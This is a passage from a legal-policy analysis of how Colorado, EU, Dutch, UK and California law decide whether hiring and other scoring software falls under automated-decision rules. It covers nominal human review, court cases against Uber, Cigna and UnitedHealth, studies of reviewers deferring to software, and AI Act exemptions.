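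SIFMA made a similar argument in September about fraud detection and compliance work. Its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) objected that Standard 1 measures the software's impact without regard to the part that independent human judgment played. SIFMA "directionally supports" Standard 2 but asked to weaken it, so that a score would count as de minimis if other factors played a "significant" role rather than a "significantly larger" one. If a score counted for 70% of a decision and an interview for 30%, the interview would surely have played a significant role, and the employer could then call the score de minimis even though it was the dominant factor.

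SIFMA also wanted the department to accept that sorting accounts, applications or transactions for human review does not materially influence the decision. That is reasonable when a bank flags unusual payments and an employee examines each one. But it makes no sense for the 950 applications that nobody opens, because the sorting alone determines their outcome.

CCIA wrote before either standard existed, so it endorsed neither, but it asked for a higher threshold than the statute's wording suggests. Its proposed indicators included whether a person exercises real discretion, whether other factors have "comparable weight", and whether the decision-maker can easily disregard the output. As an example of clear material influence, CCIA described software that ranks job applicants where only the top-ranked candidates get interviews, which is nearly the same as the case of the employer with 1,000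 applications. The technology companies' association therefore agrees that the law should apply to at least this use of software.

Consumer groups also commented before the standards came out. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) supported the act's definition of "materially influence" as it stood and argued that a human "rubber stamp" should not exempt a decision. The groups noted that the legislature had already amended the law significantly to ease the burden on businesses. Standard 1 is closer to their position because it makes it harder for an employer to rely merely on a qualified person having looked at the file.

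The department's interim draft of October 6 adopted Standard 2, according to Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber welcomed that choice and the draft's list of rebuttal evidence. By the Chamber's account, the list includes the hard cut-offs mentioned earlier, independent review of substantial information, and other evidence from the time of the decision.

The cut-offs could cause trouble if the final wording allows them on the software's own score. The employer that opens only the top 50 applications could then say that it had applied its rule to everyone. That would be perverse, since setting a threshold is one of the things that raises the presumption. The corresponding passage in Standard 1 was about *other* decisive factors, such as a minimum grade average, that operate separately from the software.

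### Whether agreement is evidence of influence

The Chamber's main remaining objection was to the words "consistent with the outcome". A trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software, and the presumption still applies. Crenshaw argues that this "conflates correlation with causation" and penalizes accuracy, because a good reviewer and a good tool will often agree.

The Chamber could have put this more strongly. When an employer rejects nearly everyone, a reviewer's agreement with the software is very weak evidence that it influenced her, because even a reviewer whose choices are unrelated to the scores will usually agree with it. Suppose the recruiter reads all 1,000 applications with the scores in view but picks 50 people for reasons unrelated to the scores. By chance, two or three of her picks will also be in the software's top 50, and she and the software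 will both pass over about 902 people. Her decisions will therefore match the software's ranking for about 905 of the 1,000 applicants, although the software influenced none of them.

But besides agreement, the presumption requires that the decision-maker saw the output or that somebody used it to screen what she saw. The agreement requirement narrows the presumption. If the department simply deleted that requirement, the presumption would extend to the other 95 or so applicants, including those whom the recruiter picked against the software's ranking.

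The requirement is also useful when the software does the screening. The recruiter who opens only the top 50 applications reads them, hires five people and rejects 45. Those 45 had high scores, so their rejections were not consistent with the software's output and the presumption doesn't apply to them. In this example, it applies only to the 950 people whose applications she never opened, who are exactly the people the software turned away.

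Besides the deletion, the Chamber asked the department to replace the trigger with a test of whether the reviewer has authority and expertise, reviews independently and can reject the result. An employer can demonstrate most of these without showing what the software did. Without the presumption, the state would probably have to prove that the software influenced the decision, using records the employer holds.

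Because the employer controls those records, there is a good case for requiring it to produce the evidence. An employer that wants to prove its recruiter judges candidates independently can hide each score until she has entered her own rating, and time stamps will show whether she rated the candidate before seeing the score. The employer could easily prove this for the recruiter in the example above, who ignored the scores. Hiding the scores takes little effort if the recruitment software allows it, but it can't help with decisions the employer has already made.

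Crenshaw also argues that the trigger removes any incentive to conduct human review. That seems wrong under either standard, because a documented, independent review is the employer's best way to rebut the presumption. A review is useless as a defense only if the employer cannot show that it was independent.

CCIA proposed an indicator that does address causation, namely whether removing the output "would leave the outcome unchanged in the substantial majority of cases". This is the right kind of question, but the answer depends on which cases one counts. Suppose an employer hires five of 1,000 applicants and would have hired five different people without the software. Removing the software would change the outcome for those ten applicants and leave it the same for the other 990. Although the software determined every hire, 99% of outcomes would be unchanged if one counts all applicants,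 and none would be if one counts only the people hired. An employer free to choose which cases to count could nearly always make its software look immaterial.

The Chamber also relies on the statute's requirement that an output "affect the outcome". If this means that the decision would have been different without the software, a presumption based on agreement is a poor way to establish it. The statute permits that reading but does not require it. The legislature's examples of affecting an outcome include ranking, scoring and "meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". A ranking that determines which applications a recruiter reads first alters how she decides, even if she would have rejected the same person anyway.

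### The final rules and the xAI lawsuit

The October 6 text was a draft. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* stated that the office would consider comments received through the October 26 hearing when it wrote the final rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the hearing complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to prepare.

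The act requires final rules by January 1, 2027, on disclosures after an adverse decision and on consumers' rights, but rules on material influence are optional. If the attorney general left them out, employers would have to interpret the two statutory conditions themselves, without either standard or a presumption.

Mills (2026) reported on October 8 in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued in April over the 2024 act, and that the litigation was ongoing. Because the legislature has replaced the statute that xAI challenged, a ruling on the old text would not determine which reading of "materially influence" applies.

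Employers that misjudge the test will have some protection even after enforcement begins. According to Crenshaw, the department said in a letter with the interim draft that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms come into compliance. The Chamber wanted a firmer commitment of at least twelve months after the final rules, and SIFMA proposed an enforcement date of January 1, 2028. Under the act, the attorney general must generally give a firm sixty days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This protection is fair to an employer in honest doubt, but it also lets an employer try the argument that its software only assists. If the state disagrees, the employer will often have time to start sending notices before it faces a penalty.

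### One hiring tool under each version

The next table applies each version to three ways of using the same scoring software on 1,000 applicants, assuming that the software is the kind of technology the law covers. The results are for an applicant with a low score whom the employer rejected.

| Version | Recruiter opens only the 50 highest scores | Recruiter rates all 1,000, and the software counts for 49% | Recruiter reads all 1,000 with the score on screen |
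|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, statute alone | Covered | Probably covered | Arguable |
| New York City, 2023 rule | Covered, as sole reliance | Outside, unless the formula overrules her rating | Outside, unless the score outweighs every other criterion |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Covered | Covered | Covered if she consulted the score, since it could alter the outcome |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 without rules | Covered | Probably covered | Depends on whether the score affected the outcome |
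| Colorado, Standard 1 | Presumed covered, and hard to rebut | Presumed covered, and 49% is not trifling | Presumed covered, unless she can show an independent judgment |
| Colorado, Standard 2 | Presumed covered, with no human review to rebut it | Presumed covered, since 51% is hardly a "significantly larger role" | Presumed covered, but a documented review may rebut it |
| Colorado, October interim draft, by Crenshaw's account | As Standard 2, unless the cut-off on the score counts as rebuttal | As Standard 2 | As Standard 2 |

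The employer that leaves 950 applications unopened has the weakest argument that its software only assists, because each version either covers that practice or presumes it is covered. The 49% formula helps mainly in New York City. In Colorado, an employer gains more by dropping the formula and having the recruiter read every application with the score beside it, particularly under Standard 2.

If the recruiter reads each application carefully, the employer has changed its practice and may deserve to fall outside the law. But very little has changed for applicants if she spends ten seconds on each one and follows the software's score. The records could be identical in both cases unless the employer logs how long each application was open or what she thought before she saw the score.

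## Adding a human reviewer who does not decide

Some laws apply only to decisions that software makes without a person. A firm may be able to avoid such a law by having an employee look at each result and approve it, without arguing about how much weight a score carried. If the employee's approval has no independent effect on the outcome, the firm has nominal human review. The people affected get the same decisions as before, but they may lose the right to learn that software was involved.

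### "Solely" automated decisions in European law

The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This amounts to a ban on such decisions unless a contract with the person requires them, a law authorizes them and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

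Several of the GDPR's disclosure duties also apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A firm that makes such decisions must tell people so when it obtains their data, and must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. People can also request this information later under Article 15. A firm that can show a person took part in the decision may therefore avoid both the ban on such decisions and the duty to explain them.

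Europe's data protection authorities warn in joint guidelines that a firm "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes this warning in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. But the Dutch regulator conceded that nobody had yet fully defined what makes a review meaningful.

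In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which firms may make solely automated decisions. The proposal would let a firm rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. It would keep the word "solely", so adding a human reviewer would still remove a decision from the article's scope. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's own version of Article 22 and treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The Act puts the regulators' reading into statute but does not settle the dispute over what counts as "meaningful".

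### When the score is already the decision

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

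In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to deal with the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, so the calculation also had a significant effect.

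The CJEU located the decision in SCHUFA's scoring, before any human reviewer was involved. A loan officer may well have read the woman's file, but nobody at SCHUFA had judged her. The Court's main practical reason was that otherwise SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, would not have to explain it, while the bank might have to but would generally not have the information. The Court called this gap a risk of circumventing Article 22.

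Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. Other vendors can therefore argue that their clients behave differently. A company that sells hiring software might say employers treat its scores as one consideration among many.

The SCHUFA measure would not work well in that dispute because, as with Colorado's presumption, a match between low scores and rejections means little when an employer rejects nearly everyone. A court would learn more by comparing hiring rates for the two groups in the running example. Ten percent of the 50 highest-scoring applicants got jobs, and none of the other 950 did.

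The ruling's reach is also less clear when one firm both produces the score and makes the decision. The Court described a risk of circumvention where three parties are involved, and an employer that builds its own software has the information a rejected applicant would want. A court might then examine the human review itself. Nobody reviewed the 950 unopened applications, and the GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers, so the employer would need someone to open those files to argue that the article does not apply.

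### Why Uber's reviewers did not count

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber argued that software applying dozens of rules had only flagged the drivers, and that two members of its risk team had then decided to close the accounts. Uber's protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond what the software reported.

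The court found that Uber had decided three of the four cases solely by automated means, even though the review involved two people, a written procedure and an instruction to look at other evidence. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, quotes the court as finding the reviews, which the lower court had accepted, "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

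The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible. An interview is good evidence that a person was involved, since the driver could have contradicted Uber if it had never happened, but it doesn't show that the interviewer was open to persuasion. A firm could phone every driver for two minutes and then do what the software recommended.

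Uber seems to have lost mainly because it did not provide enough evidence. The court found that Uber had failed to show that the two employees did more than rubber-stamp the software's findings, though it did not establish that they had merely rubber-stamped them. Putting the burden of proof on Uber was sensible, since only Uber had the evidence.

The result also determined who was entitled to an explanation. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Where the right applied, the companies had to disclose the factors the software considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything. The court did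 not order this disclosure for the driver whom Uber had interviewed.

Metikoš thinks the court read the right too narrowly. The GDPR requires information about automated decision-making "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, which can be read as a minimum. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority granted a request even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš also argues that people have an interest in an explanation when an algorithm has played a crucial supporting role in a human's final decision. This seems right, since the interviewed driver had as much reason as the others to want to know why the software flagged him, and an explanation would have helped him most before the interview.

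The drivers won their case but did not get their explanation quickly. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks working conditions, records a further ruling against Uber in October 2023. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union ADCU, the district court found Uber had not complied with the order to explain its decisions about two drivers. The penalty was growing by €4,000 a day.

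Some automated decisions happen too fast for a firm to add even a nominal reviewer. Ola's drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's *Ola / Drivers*. In a 2026 collective action against Uber, the claimants allege that the company violates Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and assigning rides without human intervention, according to a document on the Dutch courts' website, Rechtspraak. No court has accepted these allegations in that document. If the claimants win, Uber could hardly respond by having an employee approve each ride while the passenger waits.

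### What the Dutch regulator looks for

The Dutch regulator published its final guidance on July 23, 2025, after a public consultation. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* describes a four-part framework, and Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) stresses that the intervention must not be merely symbolic. The March draft had the same general structure, covering the reviewers, the technology, the process and the organization's responsibility. The draft's questions are useful because they are about working conditions, which are harder to fake than a job title.

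One factor is whether reviewers can consider anything the software didn't. In the draft's example, software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but a manager would see that she had a dentist's appointment. If reviewers can't consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. Another factor is workload. The draft sets no minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it treats daily quotas as a warning sign.

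Reviewers can also have authority only on paper. In one of the draft's examples, a manager receives an alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that the software has confused two people, but nobody has told the manager how to correct the system. Reviewers may also hesitate to overrule software if they expect blame for a mistake, especially in an organization that punishes wrong overrides but not wrong approvals.

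Even a conscientious reviewer can end up following a score. People tend to hold on to the first figure they see, so a label such as "potential fraudster" affects how they read everything after it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft describes an interviewer who thinks a job candidate lacks leadership qualities and then learns that an algorithm rated her 9 for leadership based on her cover letter. He may start to doubt himself because he can't express his own impression as a number.

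In October 2024, the regulator also advised the Dutch government on software that only chooses which tax and benefits cases a person will examine (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, 2024). According to a government answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the regulator advised that authorities may use automated risk selection without a specific legal basis if it serves only to decide whether to make inquiries, any consequences follow only after meaningful human handling, and further conditions are met.

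An employer might try to rely on this, because its software also selects files for a person to read. But a taxpayer whom the software selects gets a human review before anything happens to her, and a taxpayer it passes over is left alone. In hiring, a person reviews the 50 applicants the software selects, and the 950 it passes over are rejected without human review.

### How California narrowed its definition

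California reached a similar rule by a different route, and small changes in wording between drafts affected which systems were covered. In 2023, the California Privacy Protection Agency first defined automated decisionmaking technology to include software that helped "facilitate" human decisions. Its later *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* covered technology used to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Using an output as a key factor in a human's decision counted as substantially facilitating it.

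The agency formally proposed that wording in November 2024. In May 2025 it changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace", and its board adopted the revised wording on July 24, 2025. The next table shows how each version applies to a recruiter who reads all 1,000 applications with the software's score on her screen.

| Version | Software counts as ADMT if it | Result for this recruiter's employer |
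|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft | Facilitates a human decision | Covered |
| November 2024 proposal | Substantially facilitates a human decision | Covered if the score was a key factor |
| Final regulations | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Outside, if her review passes the test of human involvement |

The final definition, which Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes, says that software substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output "to make a decision without human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer who

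- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyzes the output and any other relevant information; and
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An employee who approves every result without analyzing it fails this test, and the law then treats the decision as made without human involvement. If the definition did not include the word "substantially", the presence of any employee might have been enough to exclude the software.

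In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the California Privacy Protection Agency said it narrowed the definition to concentrate on "a higher-risk use of ADMT", make the rules simpler for businesses to implement and bring them closer to those of other jurisdictions. It added that it might revisit the definition. The first reason has some merit, because a decision that nobody checks is probably riskier than one that somebody does. But this supports stricter treatment of unchecked decisions, not exempting checked ones from notice, which is the mildest duty in the regulations. The agency could have kept the wider definition for notices and used the narrower one for the right to opt out.

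### What business groups and critics said

Businesses had pressed for the change. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) argued that the privacy statute did not authorize broad regulation of AI and that opt-out rights should apply only to significant decisions "made without human involvement". The final definition uses almost the same phrase.

After the California Privacy Protection Agency revised the text, some businesses asked it to narrow the rules further. The agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarizes their comments and its replies. One commenter argued that the rules should apply only to fully automated systems. The agency answered that the statute refers to automated decision-making technology and does not include the word "solely". Others reasonably objected that "relevant" information was too vague. They wanted the test to be whether the reviewer was equipped to analyze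 outputs "when appropriate", with no requirement to review each result. The agency replied that a reviewer does not have to analyze all information, but it refused to change the test.

The businesses' version might have taken all 1,000 of the employer's decisions outside the law because a trained recruiter could have opened any application. Under the adopted version, the employer would have to show that the recruiter analyzed the output and other relevant information for the people she rejected, which she did not do for the 950 whose applications she never opened.

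Critics thought the revised definition would exempt software where a person had "even glancing involvement", and some said businesses had used the same strategy to get around New York City's Local Law 144. Some commenters asked the agency to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency declined, saying that the duty to analyze the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. It wrote that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", because using ADMT without complying would violate the law.

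The agency is right that a business that calls a token review "human involvement" is still legally covered. But the critics were worried about the period before enforcement, when each business assesses its own coverage. The agency's statement about time appears in a response to comments, while the regulation itself lists only knowledge, analysis and authority. Adding "time" to the text would have required nothing new of careful businesses, since by the agency's account they already have to provide it.

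Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, describes a "human involvement" exception that lets an organization use the same technology and avoid "burdensome compliance activities" if people are sufficiently involved. An employer can properly follow this advice by paying someone to judge every applicant, but an employer that just adds an approval button has only relabeled the software.

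Under Colorado's SB 26-189, "meaningful human review" is a right that a person can use after an adverse outcome, and it doesn't determine whether the law covers the software. A Colorado employer whose reviewer merely approves what the software decided would breach that right, whereas the same reviewer might help a California employer argue that it owes no notice. What an employee did before the decision can still matter in Colorado, but only as evidence of whether the software materially influenced the decision.

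Under the GDPR, a human reviewer who takes part before a decision is made can keep it outside Article 22. A person subject to a permitted automated decision can often ask for human intervention afterwards. One advantage of this later review is that the person knows about the software by then and can say what it got wrong.

### Fifteen seconds per application

Whether a recruiter can analyze an application depends partly on how long she has. Suppose a proper reading takes five minutes. The 50 applications the software passes to her then take 250 minutes, or a little over four hours. Reading all 1,000 would take about 83 hours, more than two working weeks, which is presumably why the employer bought the software. If the employer wants a human to see every application but won't pay for more than those 250 minutes, she has 15 seconds for each.

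| Time for all 1,000 applications | Time for each | What she could plausibly do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1.2 seconds | Approve the software's result |
| 4 hours 10 minutes | 15 seconds | Look at the score and the latest job title |
| 8 hours | 29 seconds | Skim the résumé |
| 83 hours 20 minutes | 5 minutes | Read the résumé and cover letter |

A recruiter can check in fifteen seconds whether an applicant for a nursing post has a license, but needs longer to decide whether six years of running a restaurant counts as management experience. An employer that claims human involvement in the second kind of judgment should have to explain how its recruiter made it so fast.

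The employer can have a defensible process without paying for 83 hours of review. The recruiter could spend 30 seconds on each of 900 applications and five minutes on each of the 100 that seemed hardest to judge, which would take just under 16 hours, or two working days. She would need to pick those 100 herself, exercising some judgment about every applicant, because if the software picked them by score, it would again be deciding who gets a proper reading.

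### Two lawsuits over medical reviewers

In March 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the procedure. When it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial. ProPublica said internal documents showed doctors denying more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could sign 50 denials at a time without opening a patient's file.

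Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx is simple sorting technology that doesn't use AI, speeds up payment for routine procedures, and runs only after patients have been treated. Some of this may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint. A doctor's signature adds nothing to a claim that needs only a comparison of two codes, and no doctor can exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds on a claim that needs it. The average could also be misleading if doctors signed large batches of obvious mismatches and spent longer on the rest, which only the full records would show.

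Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the plausible allegations in a complaint are true, so the ruling did not establish that the reviews were a sham.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital. Families who sued in Minnesota in November 2023 allege that the insurer used these estimates to cut off payment against the advice of patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for planning care and that the company's medical directors make coverage decisions under the plan's terms and the government's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the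 duty of good faith proceed. The judge did not decide whether the families' allegations were true.

The most quoted allegation is that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and about two reversals. A terrible tool could produce these figures, but so could a fairly good one if the few patients it wrongly denied were the ones who appealed.

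The complaint also alleges that the company expected employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who deviated. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If this is true, employees could depart from the software's prediction only by an amount too small to matter to a patient.

The surviving claims in these cases depend largely on the insurers' promises, including that medical staff would make the decisions. Neither case is about a duty to disclose the use of software. Under the GDPR, a firm points to its nominal reviewer to argue that it owes no explanation. But an insurer that has promised its customers a doctor's judgment can break that promise if the doctor doesn't exercise any.

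### How often reviewers overrule software

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 occupations, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. People who saw no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the recommendations favored one racial group, participants favored it too, in up to 90% of cases.

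These participants had the résumés and full authority to ignore the advice, so an employer could have presented their choices as human decisions. But the experiment probably exaggerates how closely a recruiter would follow software in an ordinary case. The researchers made the competing applicants similarly qualified, which left little reason to overrule a recommendation, and the participants would never have to work with anyone they picked. Still, close cases are common in hiring, and they are where a recruiter is most likely to want help from a score.

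Other experiments have found less deference. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, published in 2023, including one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. This suggests that people don't place special trust in computers, but it is less reassuring about nominal review, because a recruiter could still defer to a score as readily as she would to an experienced colleague.

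Evidence from workplaces is harder to interpret, but it shows real incentives that reviewers face. Polish job centers once used software to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. According to the Dutch regulator's draft, staff learned from a handbook that the system would record any change they made. One adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check corrections and staff would "have to explain themselves". AlgorithmWatch, a research group, reported in 2019 that staff had changed fewer than 1% of results.

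A high override rate doesn't prove that the review worked, either. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed London police using live facial recognition and reported the results in 2019. The software produced 42 possible matches, and officers dismissed 16 of them, or 38%. Even so, officers were far too ready to believe the software, as 14 of the 22 people they went on to stop were the wrong person.

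### Records that would show a real review

An override rate is only a starting point, as the Dutch regulator also says. A recruiter who overrules the software in 1% of cases may be approving its results without scrutiny, or the software may be very good. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how often she would have disagreed with the software if she hadn't seen its score.

An employer could test whether the scores influence its recruiter by hiding them for a random sample of applications. Suppose the recruiter reads 100 low-scoring applications without seeing the scores and thinks eight deserve an interview. She reads another 100 with the scores and picks only one. The difference suggests that about seven in every hundred low-scoring applicants, or about 67 of the 950, lose a chance at an interview because she sees their scores. Samples of this size give only a rough estimate, but a large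 employer could repeat the test every few months.

The regulator also suggests planting mistakes to test reviewers. An employer could add ten fictitious applications from obviously strong candidates and give them low scores. A recruiter who catches half of such errors on average would miss all ten less than once in a thousand tests, so one who misses them all is almost certainly not reading the applications properly. The test doesn't show whether a recruiter would catch subtler mistakes, and she may behave differently if she learns it is coming.

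Time stamps are cheaper because many recruitment systems could collect them automatically. They can reveal a review that took 1.2 seconds, but not one in which the recruiter left a file open without reading it. It helps to combine them with a record of what else the recruiter consulted, such as a work sample or a former employer. Notes of a conversation with the applicant are better still, because the applicant can confirm or deny that it took place.

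The employer's instructions to its reviewers may reveal more than any of these logs. Daily quotas, a target for agreement with the software, or a rule requiring written explanations only for overrides would each suggest that the employer did not want an independent judgment. An investigator can get these documents without reconstructing individual decisions. The Dutch regulator warns that monitored reviewers may override the software less often if they know someone is counting, and relying on the instructions avoids this problem.

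## Classing the use as low-risk or unintended

An employer that can't dispute the technology or its role in the decision can still argue that the stakes are low, either because the software does only minor work in an important area or because nobody meant it for important decisions. The EU's AI Act has rules for both arguments, and Colorado's SB 26-189 has an exclusion that depends partly on what a usage policy forbids. California offers the best evidence of how such classifications work in practice, because its state agencies have twice had to list their own high-risk systems.

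### Four exemptions in the EU's AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight sensitive areas and the specific uses within them that count as high-risk, including software for recruiting or selecting people. Article 6(3) lets a developer exempt a system with one of these uses if it does one of four limited jobs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of each.

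| Exempt job | Example that qualifies | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking them, or marking some as "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed assessment | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Replacing or influencing the earlier assessment without proper human review |
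| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide that claim |

A developer needs to meet only one of these conditions and doesn't have to prove separately that the system poses little risk, which is partly why the Commission's narrow reading of the conditions matters so much. The Commission would also assess connected components as a single system. A vendor therefore couldn't split a ranking tool into one module that extracts facts from résumés and another that sorts the applicants, and claim that each does a procedural task.

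A human reviewer helps a firm less under the AI Act than under the GDPR. In the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, so it can't take a recruitment tool out of Annex III. It matters only as evidence that the tool itself performs one of the limited tasks the Act exempts from the high-risk class. An employer with 1,000 applications for five openings would therefore still be using a high-risk system even if a person approved the software's ranking.

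That employer's tool wouldn't be exempt anyway, because a system that profiles people can't use any of the four exemptions. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work, and scoring each applicant does that. The rule can also apply to software that evaluates someone other than the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions. It might have qualified as pattern detection, but it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it remains high-risk.

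Software can handle personal data without profiling anyone. A tool that removes duplicate applications could still be exempt. So could one that copies job titles and dates into a table, since the Act's preamble gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a procedural task. The language model that described the restaurant manager's experience as "limited" evaluated her, so its developer would struggle to call its work procedural.

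### Registering a claimed exemption

Before selling a system or putting it into use, a developer that claims an exemption must document what the system is for, why it falls under Annex III, which condition for exemption it meets, and why it doesn't profile anyone. The developer must also register the system in the EU database. This is an improvement on Colorado's law, which lets firms decide for themselves whether it covers them.

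The European Commission's proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, would have abolished the registration requirement. According to Cooley, a law firm, the European Parliament and the Council rejected that change and kept the requirement in a simplified form. The amendments became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026. Its preamble calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

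The simplified entry no longer includes a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the member states where the system is available. The public will be able to see which condition a developer relies on but not why the developer thinks the system meets it. National authorities can still request the full assessment. The developer has to write that assessment anyway, so omitting the summary saves very little work, but it removes the part of the entry that outsiders could most easily have challenged.

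A larger gap is that the database covers exempt systems only if their developers accept that the systems fall under Annex III. A developer that concludes its product isn't for recruitment, or isn't AI, has nothing to register. A developer that wanted to avoid attention would do better to make one of those arguments than to claim an exemption.

The duty to document and register an exemption starts on December 2, 2027, with the other rules for Annex III systems, sixteen months later than originally planned. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028, but the four exemptions don't apply to it. Systems already on the market by the relevant date escape the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, and the European Union lets developers keep selling copies of the same model. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.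 A vendor of résumé-ranking software for private employers therefore has a good reason to launch it by November 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, since it could escape the rules without relabeling anything.

National authorities can review a classification and order a developer to comply. They can also fine a developer that misclassified a system to circumvent the rules, so an honest mistake should not, in principle, lead to this fine. It is still uncertain how authorities will interpret the four conditions, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and the May text was a draft. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

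### When a usage policy affects coverage

A developer can also argue that it never meant its product for high-stakes decisions. This is often true of a general-purpose chatbot, which one customer may use to draft emails and another to rank job applicants.

Under the AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the developer sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission would disregard an exclusion of high-risk uses in the terms of service if the developer's marketing or examples promote those uses. If the materials present a product as broadly useful and don't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable.

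Colorado's exclusion covers technology that converses with consumers to inform them, answer questions or generate content. It applies only if the technology is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in such a decision. A vendor that forbids hiring decisions in its terms but advertises a résumé-ranking feature fails the first condition, so Colorado and the EU agree on this point.

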